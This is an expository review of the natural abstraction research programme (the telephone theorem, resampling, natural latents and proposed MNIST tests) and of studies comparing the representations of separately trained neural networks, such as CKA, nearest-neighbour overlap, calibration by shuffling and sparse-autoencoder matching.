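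Wentworth's own counterexample shows that information can survive imperfectly through any number of generations, so the theorem shouldn't be read as "information survives perfectly or not at all". Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, each with a small random error, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each piece, and so on. If a cut is typically off by 1 millimetre and the original's length was uncertain by about 10 millimetres beforehand, the two strings in the first generation together provide 3.8 bits of information about that length. Later generations provide less, but never less than 3.3 bits, because the number of strings keeps growing and their average hardly drifts. With a single string in each generation, only half a bit would be left after 100 copies.

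The average length in one generation never exactly equals the average in the next, so a deterministic constraint exists only in the limit. Chan, Lang and Jenner warned that people who know the theorem only from summaries tend to miss this point, and noted that Wentworth's summary of the theorem a few weeks later left it out.

The theorem helped with the first half of the thermometer problem, because solving equations for features that match between neighbouring layers is much easier than summing over everything in between. But the resulting summary depends on how one draws the layers, and it may not be small, since for a chain of perfect copies it is the whole message.

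By September 2021 the project's six months were over. Wentworth's update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* mostly described his reasoning along the way, and he pointed readers to the telephone theorem as one of the main results.

### Redundant information through resampling

In early 2022, Wentworth tried to remove the dependence on layers with the resampling definition, under which information is redundant if it survives when variables are repeatedly resampled one at a time.

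He illustrated this with a coin flip and a written record of it. If the record is always right, one can discard either and restore it from the other any number of times. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of changing the result. After ten redraws, less than a hundredth of a bit of information about the original flip is left.

Most real cases fall between these. Suppose 1,000,000 people measure the same stick with independent errors, and we alternately redraw the stick's length from the measurements and the measurements from the length. The length drifts by about a thousandth of one person's measurement error in each round. After 100 rounds it has hardly moved, but after a few million it has moved by more than a typical measurement error. Whether the length counts as redundant therefore depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds grows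 faster. Wentworth wrote that he would handle such subtleties by ignoring them and "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later".

Statisticians use almost the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to quickly stop depending on the starting point, but Wentworth was interested in the cases where that dependence lasts.

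He made two main claims about the procedure. The first was that if each part of a system interacts only with its neighbours, this should still be true once we know all the redundant information. The second was that distant parts of the system are independent given the redundant information, however one chooses the layers between them. He argued that information can travel far only if every layer in between contains it. Resampling a single variable disturbs at most one layer, and the lost information can be recovered from the others. Resampling therefore preserves any information that reaches distant parts.

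Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of the first claim was wrong and that the claim itself might be false. They thought the second argument was plausible but couldn't be sure that it could be proved carefully, partly because it was unclear in what sense the process converges. They pointed out that copies are a problem for this argument too. If a system consists of unrelated variables with one copy of each, resampling them one at a time preserves everything. One would have to resample several variables at a time, and there is no principled way to choose how many.

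*The Lightcone Theorem* (Wentworth, May 2023) proposed a new foundation to replace the telephone theorem, based on how fast influence can spread. If each variable is redrawn using only its neighbours, then after T rounds its value can depend only on the starting state and on random draws made within T links of it. Two variables more than 2T links apart share no random draws, so they are independent given the starting state. This holds at finite distances, without taking limits. But the starting state is as large as the system, so the theorem doesn't provide a small summary.

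### The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

Wentworth turned to the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, for the other half of the problem, finding a compact way to write down what remains. The theorem states, roughly, that independent measurements have a summary of fixed size, however many measurements there are, only if they follow an exponential family. For example, one needs only the number of heads to estimate a coin's bias from a given number of flips. For a bell curve, the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares are enough.

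Wentworth extended this to variables that aren't independent, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. Let θ be the unknown quantity, and suppose that a summary of D numbers captures everything the variables reveal about it. Then their distribution has the form

P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp( Σ u(θ) · gᵢ ) · Π hᵢ · (a few exceptional factors).

Here u(θ) and each gᵢ are lists of D numbers. Each gᵢ and hᵢ depends only on one variable and its neighbours, not on θ. Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exceptional factors can depend on θ in any way, but there are few of them if the summary is small.

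This form would need little more than 100 small local functions to specify a distribution over 100 patches with two states each, while an arbitrary distribution over them needs about 10³⁰ numbers.

Wentworth hoped to let θ be the redundant information, which would have given the low-level details the exponential form he wanted. But the theorem applies only if the details still interact locally once the redundant information is known, and this was the locality claim whose proof failed. The claim isn't obvious, because learning a total can link things that never interact. For example, separate coin flips become dependent once you know how many landed heads.

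Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a proof of the generalised theorem, apart from some technical conditions. The theorem is therefore probably sound, but its link to abstraction is missing, and so is the planned shortcut for the thermometer, which depended on that link.

### The experiments of 2022 and the complaint of 2023

Wentworth expected to have efficient algorithms for computing abstractions in simulated worlds by the middle of 2022. At the end of that year he reported that this "basically didn't happen". He mentioned two experiments but had not written them up.

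Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple local rule. The game should be a good test case because people who study it have already named its recurring patterns, such as the glider, a group of five cells that moves across the grid. The attempt mostly failed. The method may be more to blame than the game's patterns, because Wentworth's theory relies heavily on noise to erase details, and the Game of Life has no noise. He had already listed deterministic computation as a loophole in the theory.

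In the other, he calculated abstractions that were "local" in a certain sense inside an image-generating neural network, and reported that this worked quite well. This is his most relevant experiment because it used a trained network. But without the design or the numbers, readers can't tell what the network's abstractions were, whether a person would recognise them, or what a bad result would have looked like.

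In March 2023, in *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner called the lack of major experiments worrying, given that Wentworth considered the hypothesis mostly empirical. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. By the end of 2022 he conceded that he was closing the gap between theory and practice more slowly than he had expected, but he wasn't too worried. Chan, Lang and Jenner accepted that some experiments need theory first, but they weren't sure the programme was much closer to a major test than it had been two years earlier. They also thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on the Universality Hypothesis without the programme.

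They also considered the defence that one person can have the ideas while others do the proofs and experiments. They had no objection to this division of labour in principle, but it hadn't happened. The telephone theorem, for example, went about a year and a half without a full proof until they wrote one.

### A proposed test on handwritten digits

Chan, Lang and Jenner described an experiment that they thought people could already attempt, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. One would first train a model that assigns a probability to every possible image, then train a function Λ that summarizes an image. Λ would start by copying the whole image, then discard as much as possible while keeping the pixels nearly independent of one another given Λ. If the theory is right, Λ should record which digit the image shows and something about the handwriting,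 such as its slant. If the training images were all sevens, Λ should record only the handwriting.

A companion experiment would redraw an image pixel by pixel many times. If the theory is right, a messy seven should turn into other sevens in a similar style, and the information that is preserved should match Λ.

They listed several problems themselves. Keeping 784 pixels independent adds 784 terms to the training objective, and each is hard to estimate. The learned model will give high probabilities to some images that look nothing like digits, so the redundant information in the model may differ from that in real handwriting. And Λ might store the digit in a form that nobody can read, in which case one couldn't tell whether the theory had failed or Λ was just hard to interpret.

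Using pixels as the observables causes another problem. For pixels to be independent given Λ, Λ has to fix the edge of every pen stroke, because neighbouring pixels on an edge all depend on its exact position. Even a perfect Λ would therefore contain far more than the digit and its style.

### What a direct test would involve

Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions, mediation and redundancy, allow a better test because each has an error measured in bits. A researcher would choose the observables, propose a latent, estimate its errors, compare them with those of a trivial latent, and then check whether a trained network represents the proposed latent.

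Single pixels are poor observables here too, because one pixel reveals almost nothing about which digit the image shows. The top and bottom of the image are better, with a strip between them left out so that they don't share the ends of the same strokes. But a tester who tries fifty ways of dividing the image will probably find one that makes the digit look like a natural latent. The division should follow a rule fixed in advance, such as a minimum distance between the parts, and the same rule should be applied to other datasets.

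The latent can be a human concept, such as the digit itself, or it can be computed. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* describes how to compute a latent from the distribution alone, by redrawing all the observables at once, each given the original values of the others. For the two cards of matching colour, this replaces each card with a random card of the same colour, so the new pair reveals only the colour of the original cards. For images, the method needs an accurate model of the bottom of a picture given the top, and any flaws in that model will end up in the latent.

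Redundancy is the easier condition to check. If a classifier sees only the top of the image and assigns probabilities to the ten digits, its cross-entropy (the average error in bits, which such classifiers are already trained to minimise) is at least H(Λ | X1). A low cross-entropy therefore proves that the redundancy error is small, but a high one is inconclusive because a better classifier might exist.

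Mediation is much harder, because it concerns everything that the two parts have in common:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) = H(X2 | Λ) − H(X2 | X1, Λ).

On average, a model of the images can only overestimate each of these entropies, so the difference between two estimates may be too high or too low. For example, if the true values are 100 and 90 bits and the models overestimate them by 4 and 7 bits, the estimated mediation error is 7 bits instead of 10. Another common method trains a network to match the top of each image with its own bottom among N candidates. Its estimate cannot exceed log₂ N, about 10 bits for 1,000 candidates, so it can miss a large error completely.

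A candidate latent should have a lower total error than a constant, which is the trivial latent. Suppose the top and bottom of a digit share 8 bits, and each alone leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty about which digit it is. The constant's total error is then 8 bits. The digit's identity has an entropy of about 3.3 bits, so it can explain at most 3.3 of the 8 shared bits. Its mediation error is therefore at least 4.7 bits and its total error at least 5.3, which is better than the constant but still far from a natural latent. In general, a concept with few bits can be a natural latent only over observables that share few bits. It is therefore more likely to be one over observables with little else in common, such as two photographs of the same kind of animal taken in different places, than over two halves of one picture.

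Researchers usually compare the latent with a trained network by using a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the concept off the network's internal activations. If the network's internal state is a good mediator and the concept is a good redund, the translation theorem guarantees that the state determines the concept. When a probe fails despite estimates that these conditions hold, either the error estimates were wrong or the concept is there in a form too complicated for the probe, and neither would contradict the theorem.

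Checking only whether the activations contain information about a concept is also a weak test. Activations are high-precision numbers that often determine the whole input exactly, so by this measure the network has learned every concept. Testers have to add noise to the activations or restrict the probe, and the result then depends on how much noise they add or how simple the probe is.

A test that could count against the hypothesis needs a control. For example, one could add two artificial marks to every training image, a small symbol repeated in all four corners and a different symbol with four times the area in the middle, so that both marks cover the same total area. If redundancy is what makes a concept worth learning, a network trained to compress the images should represent the repeated symbol more readily than the large one. This comparison is still confounded, because the large symbol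 is also redundant across its own pixels. The hypothesis makes a definite prediction only after someone decides which image patches count as separate observables.

Gaussian systems avoid most estimation problems because every error can be calculated exactly. *Introduction*, the opening post of the series that includes *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, previews a result about the best approximate latent between two groups of Gaussian variables. As in Wentworth's network, the shared information splits into channels, but here a channel's strength is measured by its correlation. The best latent reduces every strong channel to the same leftover correlation, which the post calls a waterline, and ignores channels already below it. The height of the waterline depends on how much mediation error one allows.

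Suppose two nearby regions share three channels with correlations of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3, and we allow a mediation error of 0.48 bits. The waterline is then 0.5, and the latent describes the first two channels. If the correlations fall to 0.8, 0.45 and 0.05 further away, the waterline for the same error is 0.6, and the latent describes only the first channel. Further still, with correlations of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, a constant latent stays within the allowed error. The post predicts that shared concepts lose their components one at a time with distance instead of gradually blurring.

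Someone could check this on a network like the one Wentworth built in 2021, and then on measurements of a real physical system that is close to Gaussian. The check would also bear on whether abstractions are discrete, which none of his early experiments tested. The same post describes the kind of theory its writer would like to see, in which theorems lead to predictions and predictions to experiments, and adds that this "mostly hasn't happened yet".

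## How similar different networks' representations are

Few studies test the natural abstraction hypothesis directly, but researchers outside the programme have gathered plenty of data on the related question of whether separately trained networks represent the same inputs similarly. The answer depends heavily on the similarity measure, and two papers from 2026 have revised it.

At each layer, a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. To compare two networks, researchers show both the same inputs and compare the relations among the points, such as which inputs lie close together. They don't compare the points directly because one space may have 768 dimensions and the other 4,096. Even in networks of equal width, the twelfth neuron of one need not correspond to the twelfth neuron of the other.

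### A global score and a local score

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most common global score. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each item and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's average. Let Y be the same kind of table for the other network. The simplest version, linear CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the pairs of items that have a large inner product in one space also have a large one in the other. Rotating either space or enlarging it uniformly makes no difference. Every pair of items counts, however far apart the two are.

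Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is a local score. For each item i, one lists the k items closest to it in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and takes the average share that the lists have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) · Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

This depends only on which items are neighbours, and not on how close they are.

Suppose two very small networks have one neuron each, and both see the same six pictures.

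| Picture | Network A | Network B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −12 | −12 | dog | fox |
| Dog | −11 | −9 | cat | fox |
| Fox | −9 | −11 | dog | cat |
| Car | 9 | 11 | van | bus |
| Van | 11 | 9 | bus | car |
| Bus | 12 | 12 | van | car |

Both columns already average zero. With one neuron each, ‖XᵀY‖ is the sum of the row-by-row products of the two columns, 684, and ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both 692. CKA is therefore 684² / 692², or 0.98. It is this high because the split between animals and vehicles accounts for nearly all the variation. But no picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so mKNN with k = 1 is 0.

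mKNN can also be high when CKA is low. For example, eight items might form four close pairs, with the two members of each pair 2 units apart. One network centres the pairs at −30, −10, 10 and 30, and the other centres the same pairs at −10, 30, −30 and 10. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so mKNN is 1, but CKA is practically 0.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

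*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when their training goals, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) differ. A photograph and its caption are both partial records of the same scene, so on this view a network that learns enough from either images or text should recover the statistics of the scenes behind them. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

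"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Each task a network has to solve rules out some ways of representing the world, so networks that solve many tasks have fewer ways left. And if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. The paper also describes a limit to convergence, which is that different sensors pick up different information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a network that learned from touch might never fully match one that learned from pictures.

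Part of their case is a survey of earlier work, much of it on model stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another with a simple trainable layer and check whether the hybrid still works. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi did this with two vision networks, one trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. The hybrid still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Later researchers joined an English text encoder to a French decoder without training any layer in between, and a vision network to a language model with a single linear map.

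Huh and colleagues then ran two comparisons, both with mKNN. In one, they ran scene photographs from the Places-365 dataset through 78 vision models with various architectures, training goals and training sets. They grouped the models by how many tasks in a standard visual benchmark each could solve, and measured the average similarity within each group. The representations of the most capable models clustered tightly, while those of the weak models varied more.

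The other comparison was between vision models and language models. The vision models received pictures from Wikipedia, the language models received the captions, and the test was whether pictures that a vision model represented as similar had captions that a language model also represented as similar. Language models that were better at predicting web text aligned better with vision models, in a roughly linear relationship, and better vision models aligned better with language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures paired with captions, aligned more closely with language models than the other vision models did, but lost some of that alignment after further training to classify images.

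Language models whose representations aligned more closely with those of DINOv2, a vision model trained without any text, also scored higher on tests of common sense and school mathematics. But larger language models tend to be better at most things, so this correlation doesn't show that alignment improves their scores.

These comparisons did not include people, but the survey cites other researchers' findings that vision networks resemble the visual areas of the brain and that networks judge the similarity of images much as people do.

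The scores across modalities were low in absolute terms. Huh and colleagues mention a score of 0.16 out of a possible 1, and leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. With ten neighbours per item, a score of 0.16 means a picture and its caption share 1.6 neighbours on average. Two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours if they saw 1,024 items. The vision and language models were therefore far more alike than chance would make them, but most neighbours still differed.

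### Why larger networks look more alike

If networks' representations are converging, similarity scores should rise as networks get larger and better. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many of these scores rise with size even when the networks have nothing in common.

Wide networks can get high CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. In a space with many more dimensions than there are items, random points are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each item is similar only to itself. Any wide enough network with random activations has this same pattern of similarities, which raises the CKA score between any two of them. For two unrelated networks of width d whose activations are pure noise, linear CKA on n items is about d / (n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 for a width of 256, 0.5 for a width of 1,024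 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096.

Real activations are less spread out than noise, so the effect is smaller in real networks, but it still occurs. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models that differed only in width, on the same 1,024 pictures, and found that the score expected by chance rose with the combined width of the two models (a correlation of 0.88). They also proved that width inflates the score of networks that have some real similarity. For example, if the true CKA is 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as the networks get wider while the number of items stays the same.

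Nearest-neighbour overlap mostly escapes this problem. Two unrelated networks have an expected mKNN of k / (n − 1), whatever their width.

The other reason is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest, as Huh and colleagues did. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while networks with 40 and 60 layers have 2,400. If all these scores were independent random draws from a bell curve, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 2,400 about 3.5. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In a simulation of pure noise, the best CKA score was clearly higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

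Larger networks are usually both wider and deeper, so their CKA scores could rise together without any convergence.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what chance alone would produce for each pair of networks:

1. Compute the score s with the items correctly matched, for example each picture with its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, and compute the score again. Repeat this several hundred times.
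3. Find the threshold τ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between the two sets of items, leaving each network's width and the arrangement of its points unchanged, so any similarity that remains must come from something other than shared content. After calibration, two pairs of networks can have the same score even if their raw scores differ. A narrow pair with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets a calibrated score of 0.20, and so does a wide pair with a raw score of 0.84 and a threshold of 0.80.

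If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, step 2 has to repeat that search. The same shuffle is applied to every layer, and the highest score among the shuffled pairs becomes the chance score. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result would inflate the score again.

On artificial data, the method wrongly reported similarity between unrelated networks no more than 5% of the time, and it closely matched an existing formula that corrects CKA for width. Its guarantee assumes that the items are interchangeable. If the collection contained many near-duplicates, the shuffling would have to keep each group of them together.

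### What is left after calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison between pictures and captions with 12 language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and 17 vision models from five families, including DINOv2 and CLIP. They compared the resulting 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. For each score, they calculated the correlation with the language model's capability across the pairs.

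| Score | Kind | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | global | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | local | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | local | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes similarity is computed by rotating one network's points onto the other's as closely as possible and measuring the remaining mismatch. Unbiased CKA is a version of CKA that removes the inflation from width. Its trend was still 0.65 before calibration and vanished afterwards, which suggests that the search over layers accounted for much of the trend.

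Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence "largely disappears". A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it isn't zero, and it depends on which models are in the sample. The RV coefficient, which is mathematically the same as linear CKA here, had a calibrated correlation of 0.31 on a smaller set that included only the DINOv2 vision models.

All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored significantly above chance on both the global and the local measures, so the models share some global structure. But once the similarity expected by chance is subtracted, there is little sign that better models share more of it.

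The critique leaves the 2024 paper's main results largely intact, because Huh and colleagues measured convergence mainly with mKNN, and the trend in mKNN remained almost unchanged. It does weaken the broader claim that networks are converging on a single overall arrangement of the world.

This paper gives weaker evidence on whether networks agree about distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues used a variant of CKA that counts two items as similar only if they are closer than some chosen length. With a very short length, raw scores were near 1, and after calibration the scores for most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. They took this to mean that networks agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. But when the length is that short, each item is similar only to itself, so the table of similarities looks much the same for any network and contains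 almost no information about distances. The variant would probably have found no agreement beyond chance even if the distances had matched fairly well.

The paper proposes replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker one, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The same pattern appeared when video models of four sizes were compared with the same language models on 1,024 clips, although the local score rose with the size of the language model only for the two larger video models. As in the 2024 paper, every system was a neural network, and the comparisons included no human data.

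### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, while mKNN is local and uses only the identity of neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that the earlier comparison could not show which of these two differences mattered. The networks' representations might differ in large-scale structure, or they might differ in distances at every scale.

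To separate these possibilities, they needed a global score that ignores distances. Their solution uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. One way to build it is to link the two closest items, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair that already has a path between its members. For n items the tree has n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common:

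overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1).

For the six pictures above, network A's tree links cat–dog, dog–fox, fox–car, car–van and van–bus. Network B's tree links cat–fox, fox–dog, dog–van, van–car and car–bus. The trees share two of their five links, dog–fox and car–van, so the overlap is 0.4, which is between the mKNN score of 0 and the CKA score of 0.98.

You et al. used the same calibration, kinds of model and 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions as the February paper, again with 204 pairs of models. Tree overlap was significantly above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size. Pairs with higher mKNN also tended to have higher tree overlap (rank correlation 0.97). They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to a structure spanning all the items.

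The tree captures only limited global structure, though. An item's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, so at least half of the links in any tree are between nearest neighbours. A score based largely on these links is bound to resemble mKNN. You et al. acknowledge that individual links may be short and that the tree doesn't capture the full global geometry. Their result therefore extends the February finding a little, but it doesn't settle whether networks arrange large groups of items, such as animals and vehicles, in similar ways.

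Their test of distances is more informative. They kept the shared links fixed, and gave each one partial credit according to how well the two networks agreed on its length:

w = exp( −| log D_X − log D_Y | / τ ).

D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network. A small τ (unrelated to the calibration threshold) requires the two lengths to agree closely. The table gives the credit for a link whose lengths differ by 10%, and the average calibrated score as a share of the score without the distance requirement.

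| τ | Credit for a 10% difference | mKNN that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.001 | about 0 | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The local and global scores fall almost together, so whether a score uses distances matters more than whether it is local or global. They differ substantially only at extreme values of τ. At τ = 0.0001, 90% of model pairs still had a significant local score, compared with 40% for the tree.

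The scores were bound to fall somewhat, because no two networks agree on a distance to within a hundredth of a percent. If all the shared links had the same mismatch, the first two rows would correspond to lengths that differ by roughly 10% to 17%. Two unrelated networks might come almost as close, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

To test whether larger models agree more about distances, You and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between model size and calibrated score within each model family, then averaged the correlations over the families.

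| Which models get larger | Score | No distance requirement | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | mKNN | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Language | tree | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Vision | mKNN | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Vision | tree | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | −0.17 |

In all four rows the trend weakens significantly as the distance requirement tightens. The right-hand column is the least reliable, because only a handful of near-exact matches count at that setting, so chance makes the score noisy. At τ = 0.1, where a 10% mismatch still counts substantially toward the score, the trend has roughly halved for language models but hardly changed for vision models. So the evidence against convergence in distances is fairly strong for larger language models and considerably weaker for larger vision models.

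The overall pattern held when You et al. compared angles instead of distances, and when they measured distances with a method that allows for local curvature in each network's space. It also held for 143 pairs, each matching a video or image model with a language model, on 1,024 video clips. This study, too, compared only networks.

The most solid finding, which both 2026 papers support, is that the representations of more capable vision and language models are more alike in which items are close together. Neither paper found good evidence that the distances themselves are converging.

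### Matching single features

All of these scores compare whole layers, so a high score doesn't identify which part of one network corresponds to which part of another. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues looked for corresponding parts and found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models.

Most neurons are harder to match because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. A single neuron may then respond to parts of both cats and cars. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows how this can make similar networks look different. Suppose two networks represent the same features, but one has neurons that combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other combines 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and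 so on. Each neuron shares only one of its two features with its best match, so the best correlation is 0.5. If one network instead gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes three features equally in each neuron, the best correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

The remedy is a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. Ideally, each unit corresponds to a single feature. Longon and colleagues proved that if two networks' activations are different mixtures of the same features, few features are active at a time, and the autoencoder recovers them exactly, then the units from the two networks match perfectly. The theorem assumes the networks share their features, so it explains how similarity can be hidden but not how much similarity exists.

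They tested the idea on artificial data with 64 features, each active 10% of the time. They trained pairs of small networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons from different random starting points, and matched up the neurons of each pair by the features they combined. Almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5, so the networks did arrange the same features differently. Replacing the neurons with autoencoder units raised the matching score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because these had room for few features and had picked different ones. They used an untrained autoencoder as a control to check that the gain did not come merely from having more units.

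Longon and colleagues also trained image classifiers of identical design from different starting points on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found similar gains in the deep layers. When they used linear regression, a more flexible method, to predict one network's activations from another's, the gain appeared only if they predicted the second network's ordinary neurons from the first network's autoencoder units.

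Their experiment is the only one in this group that included people. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains recorded responses of small regions of the human brain to natural photographs. Autoencoder units predicted these responses better than the original network neurons did. This is evidence about the visual system, not about the words or concepts people use.

Longon and colleagues could give the autoencoder exactly 64 units because they had chosen the number of features in the artificial networks. Nobody knows the right number for a real network. Leask and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that autoencoders of different sizes find different units, even when trained on the activations of the same language model.

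In "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis", Leask et al. moved units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these units improved the smaller autoencoder, so it had been missing information. Others represented information it already captured. The researchers then trained another autoencoder on the units and found that many units from large autoencoders split into combinations of simpler ones. For example, a unit for Einstein split into units such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

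Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries only for text and only within a single model, but their result affects any attempt to match features between networks. If one dictionary has a unit for Einstein and the other has only the three simpler units, the match will look poor even if both networks represent Einstein equally well. A feature-matching score therefore depends on the sizes of the dictionaries as well as on the networks.

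### Translating between text encoders without paired examples

Another way to compare two networks, besides scoring their similarity, is to translate one's representations into the other's. A text encoder is a network that turns a passage into a vector, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Given two encoders' embeddings of the same passages, it is fairly easy to learn a map from one set to the other. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned such a map without paired embeddings, using a different set of texts for each encoder.

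Their method, vec2vec, sends each encoder's embeddings into a common space and out again into the other encoder's space. Since there are no correct answers to learn from, the training relies on indirect requirements:

- An embedding that goes into the common space and back to its own encoder's space should return unchanged.
- An embedding that goes to the other encoder's space and back should also return unchanged.
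- A second network, which tries to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, should fail.
- Passages that are close together before translation should be close together afterwards.

This can work only if the two clouds of points have similar shapes. Otherwise, many different maps would meet the requirements equally well, and nothing would guide the training to the right one.

The translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 to the other encoder's embeddings of the same passages, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This score can overstate the match, because some encoders give all passages vectors that point in roughly the same direction. It is more convincing that, for the best pairs of encoders, each translation could be matched to the right passage among more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings.

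This agreement looks stronger than in the vision and language comparisons, where a picture and its caption shared fewer than two neighbours in ten, but the systems were also more alike. All the encoders read text, and most had been trained to place related passages close together. One exception was CLIP, which learned its text embeddings by matching captions to pictures. The comparison didn't include people. The map is also a trained network that can bend and stretch the space, so it can succeed even if the distances between texts differ in the two encoders. The 2026 studies found the least convergence in these distances.

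## Whether similar representations support the hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell treat similarity between networks as evidence that different minds converge on the same concepts. Their 2025 paper opens by observing that people understand one another's words, that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. They also note that engineers can often graft part of one network onto another or merge two networks. Together with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, this suggests that modern networks largely share their internal representations. They conclude that convergence of concepts seems to be "the default outcome to at least a large extent".

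Their theorems don't depend on this claim, but it is a large part of the reason to think the theorems describe real minds. The argument from similar networks to the natural abstraction hypothesis needs five premises.

| Premise | Which hypothesis it bears on |
|---|---|
| Separately trained networks represent things more alike as they improve | Universality |
| What they share is concepts | Universality |
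| The structure of the world causes the similarity | Universality |
| The similarity extends to minds unlike today's networks | Universality |
| The shared concepts are natural latents | Redundant Information |

### Whether the networks share concepts

The evidence that representations are becoming more similar is good but limited. More capable vision and language models agree more about which items are close together, but You and colleagues found a weaker trend when they also required the distances to match.

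Merging is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers usually merge networks that they fine-tuned from the same original. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes an experiment from 2020 in which researchers trained copies of one network on the same data in different orders. They then tested whether the network still worked well at every point on the straight line between two copies' weights. When the copies separated at the very start of training, only the smallest network passed. Two larger image classifiers passed only if the copies had shared the first 3% and 20% of their training, respectively. So when a merge succeeds, it is probably because the networks shared part of their training.

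Similar representations also don't have to reflect similar concepts. "Nurse" and "hospital" often occur in the same passage, so a network can learn to group them from co-occurrence alone. Grouping "car" with "automobile" depends more on meaning, because a writer usually uses only one of them. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested both kinds of grouping in four language models. Three of them reliably grouped related words, but only one, Mistral, reliably grouped synonyms that look different on the page. The paper suggests that most of the models share the statistics of their training text more than they share abstract concepts, but it leaves the question open, and four models are too few to settle it.

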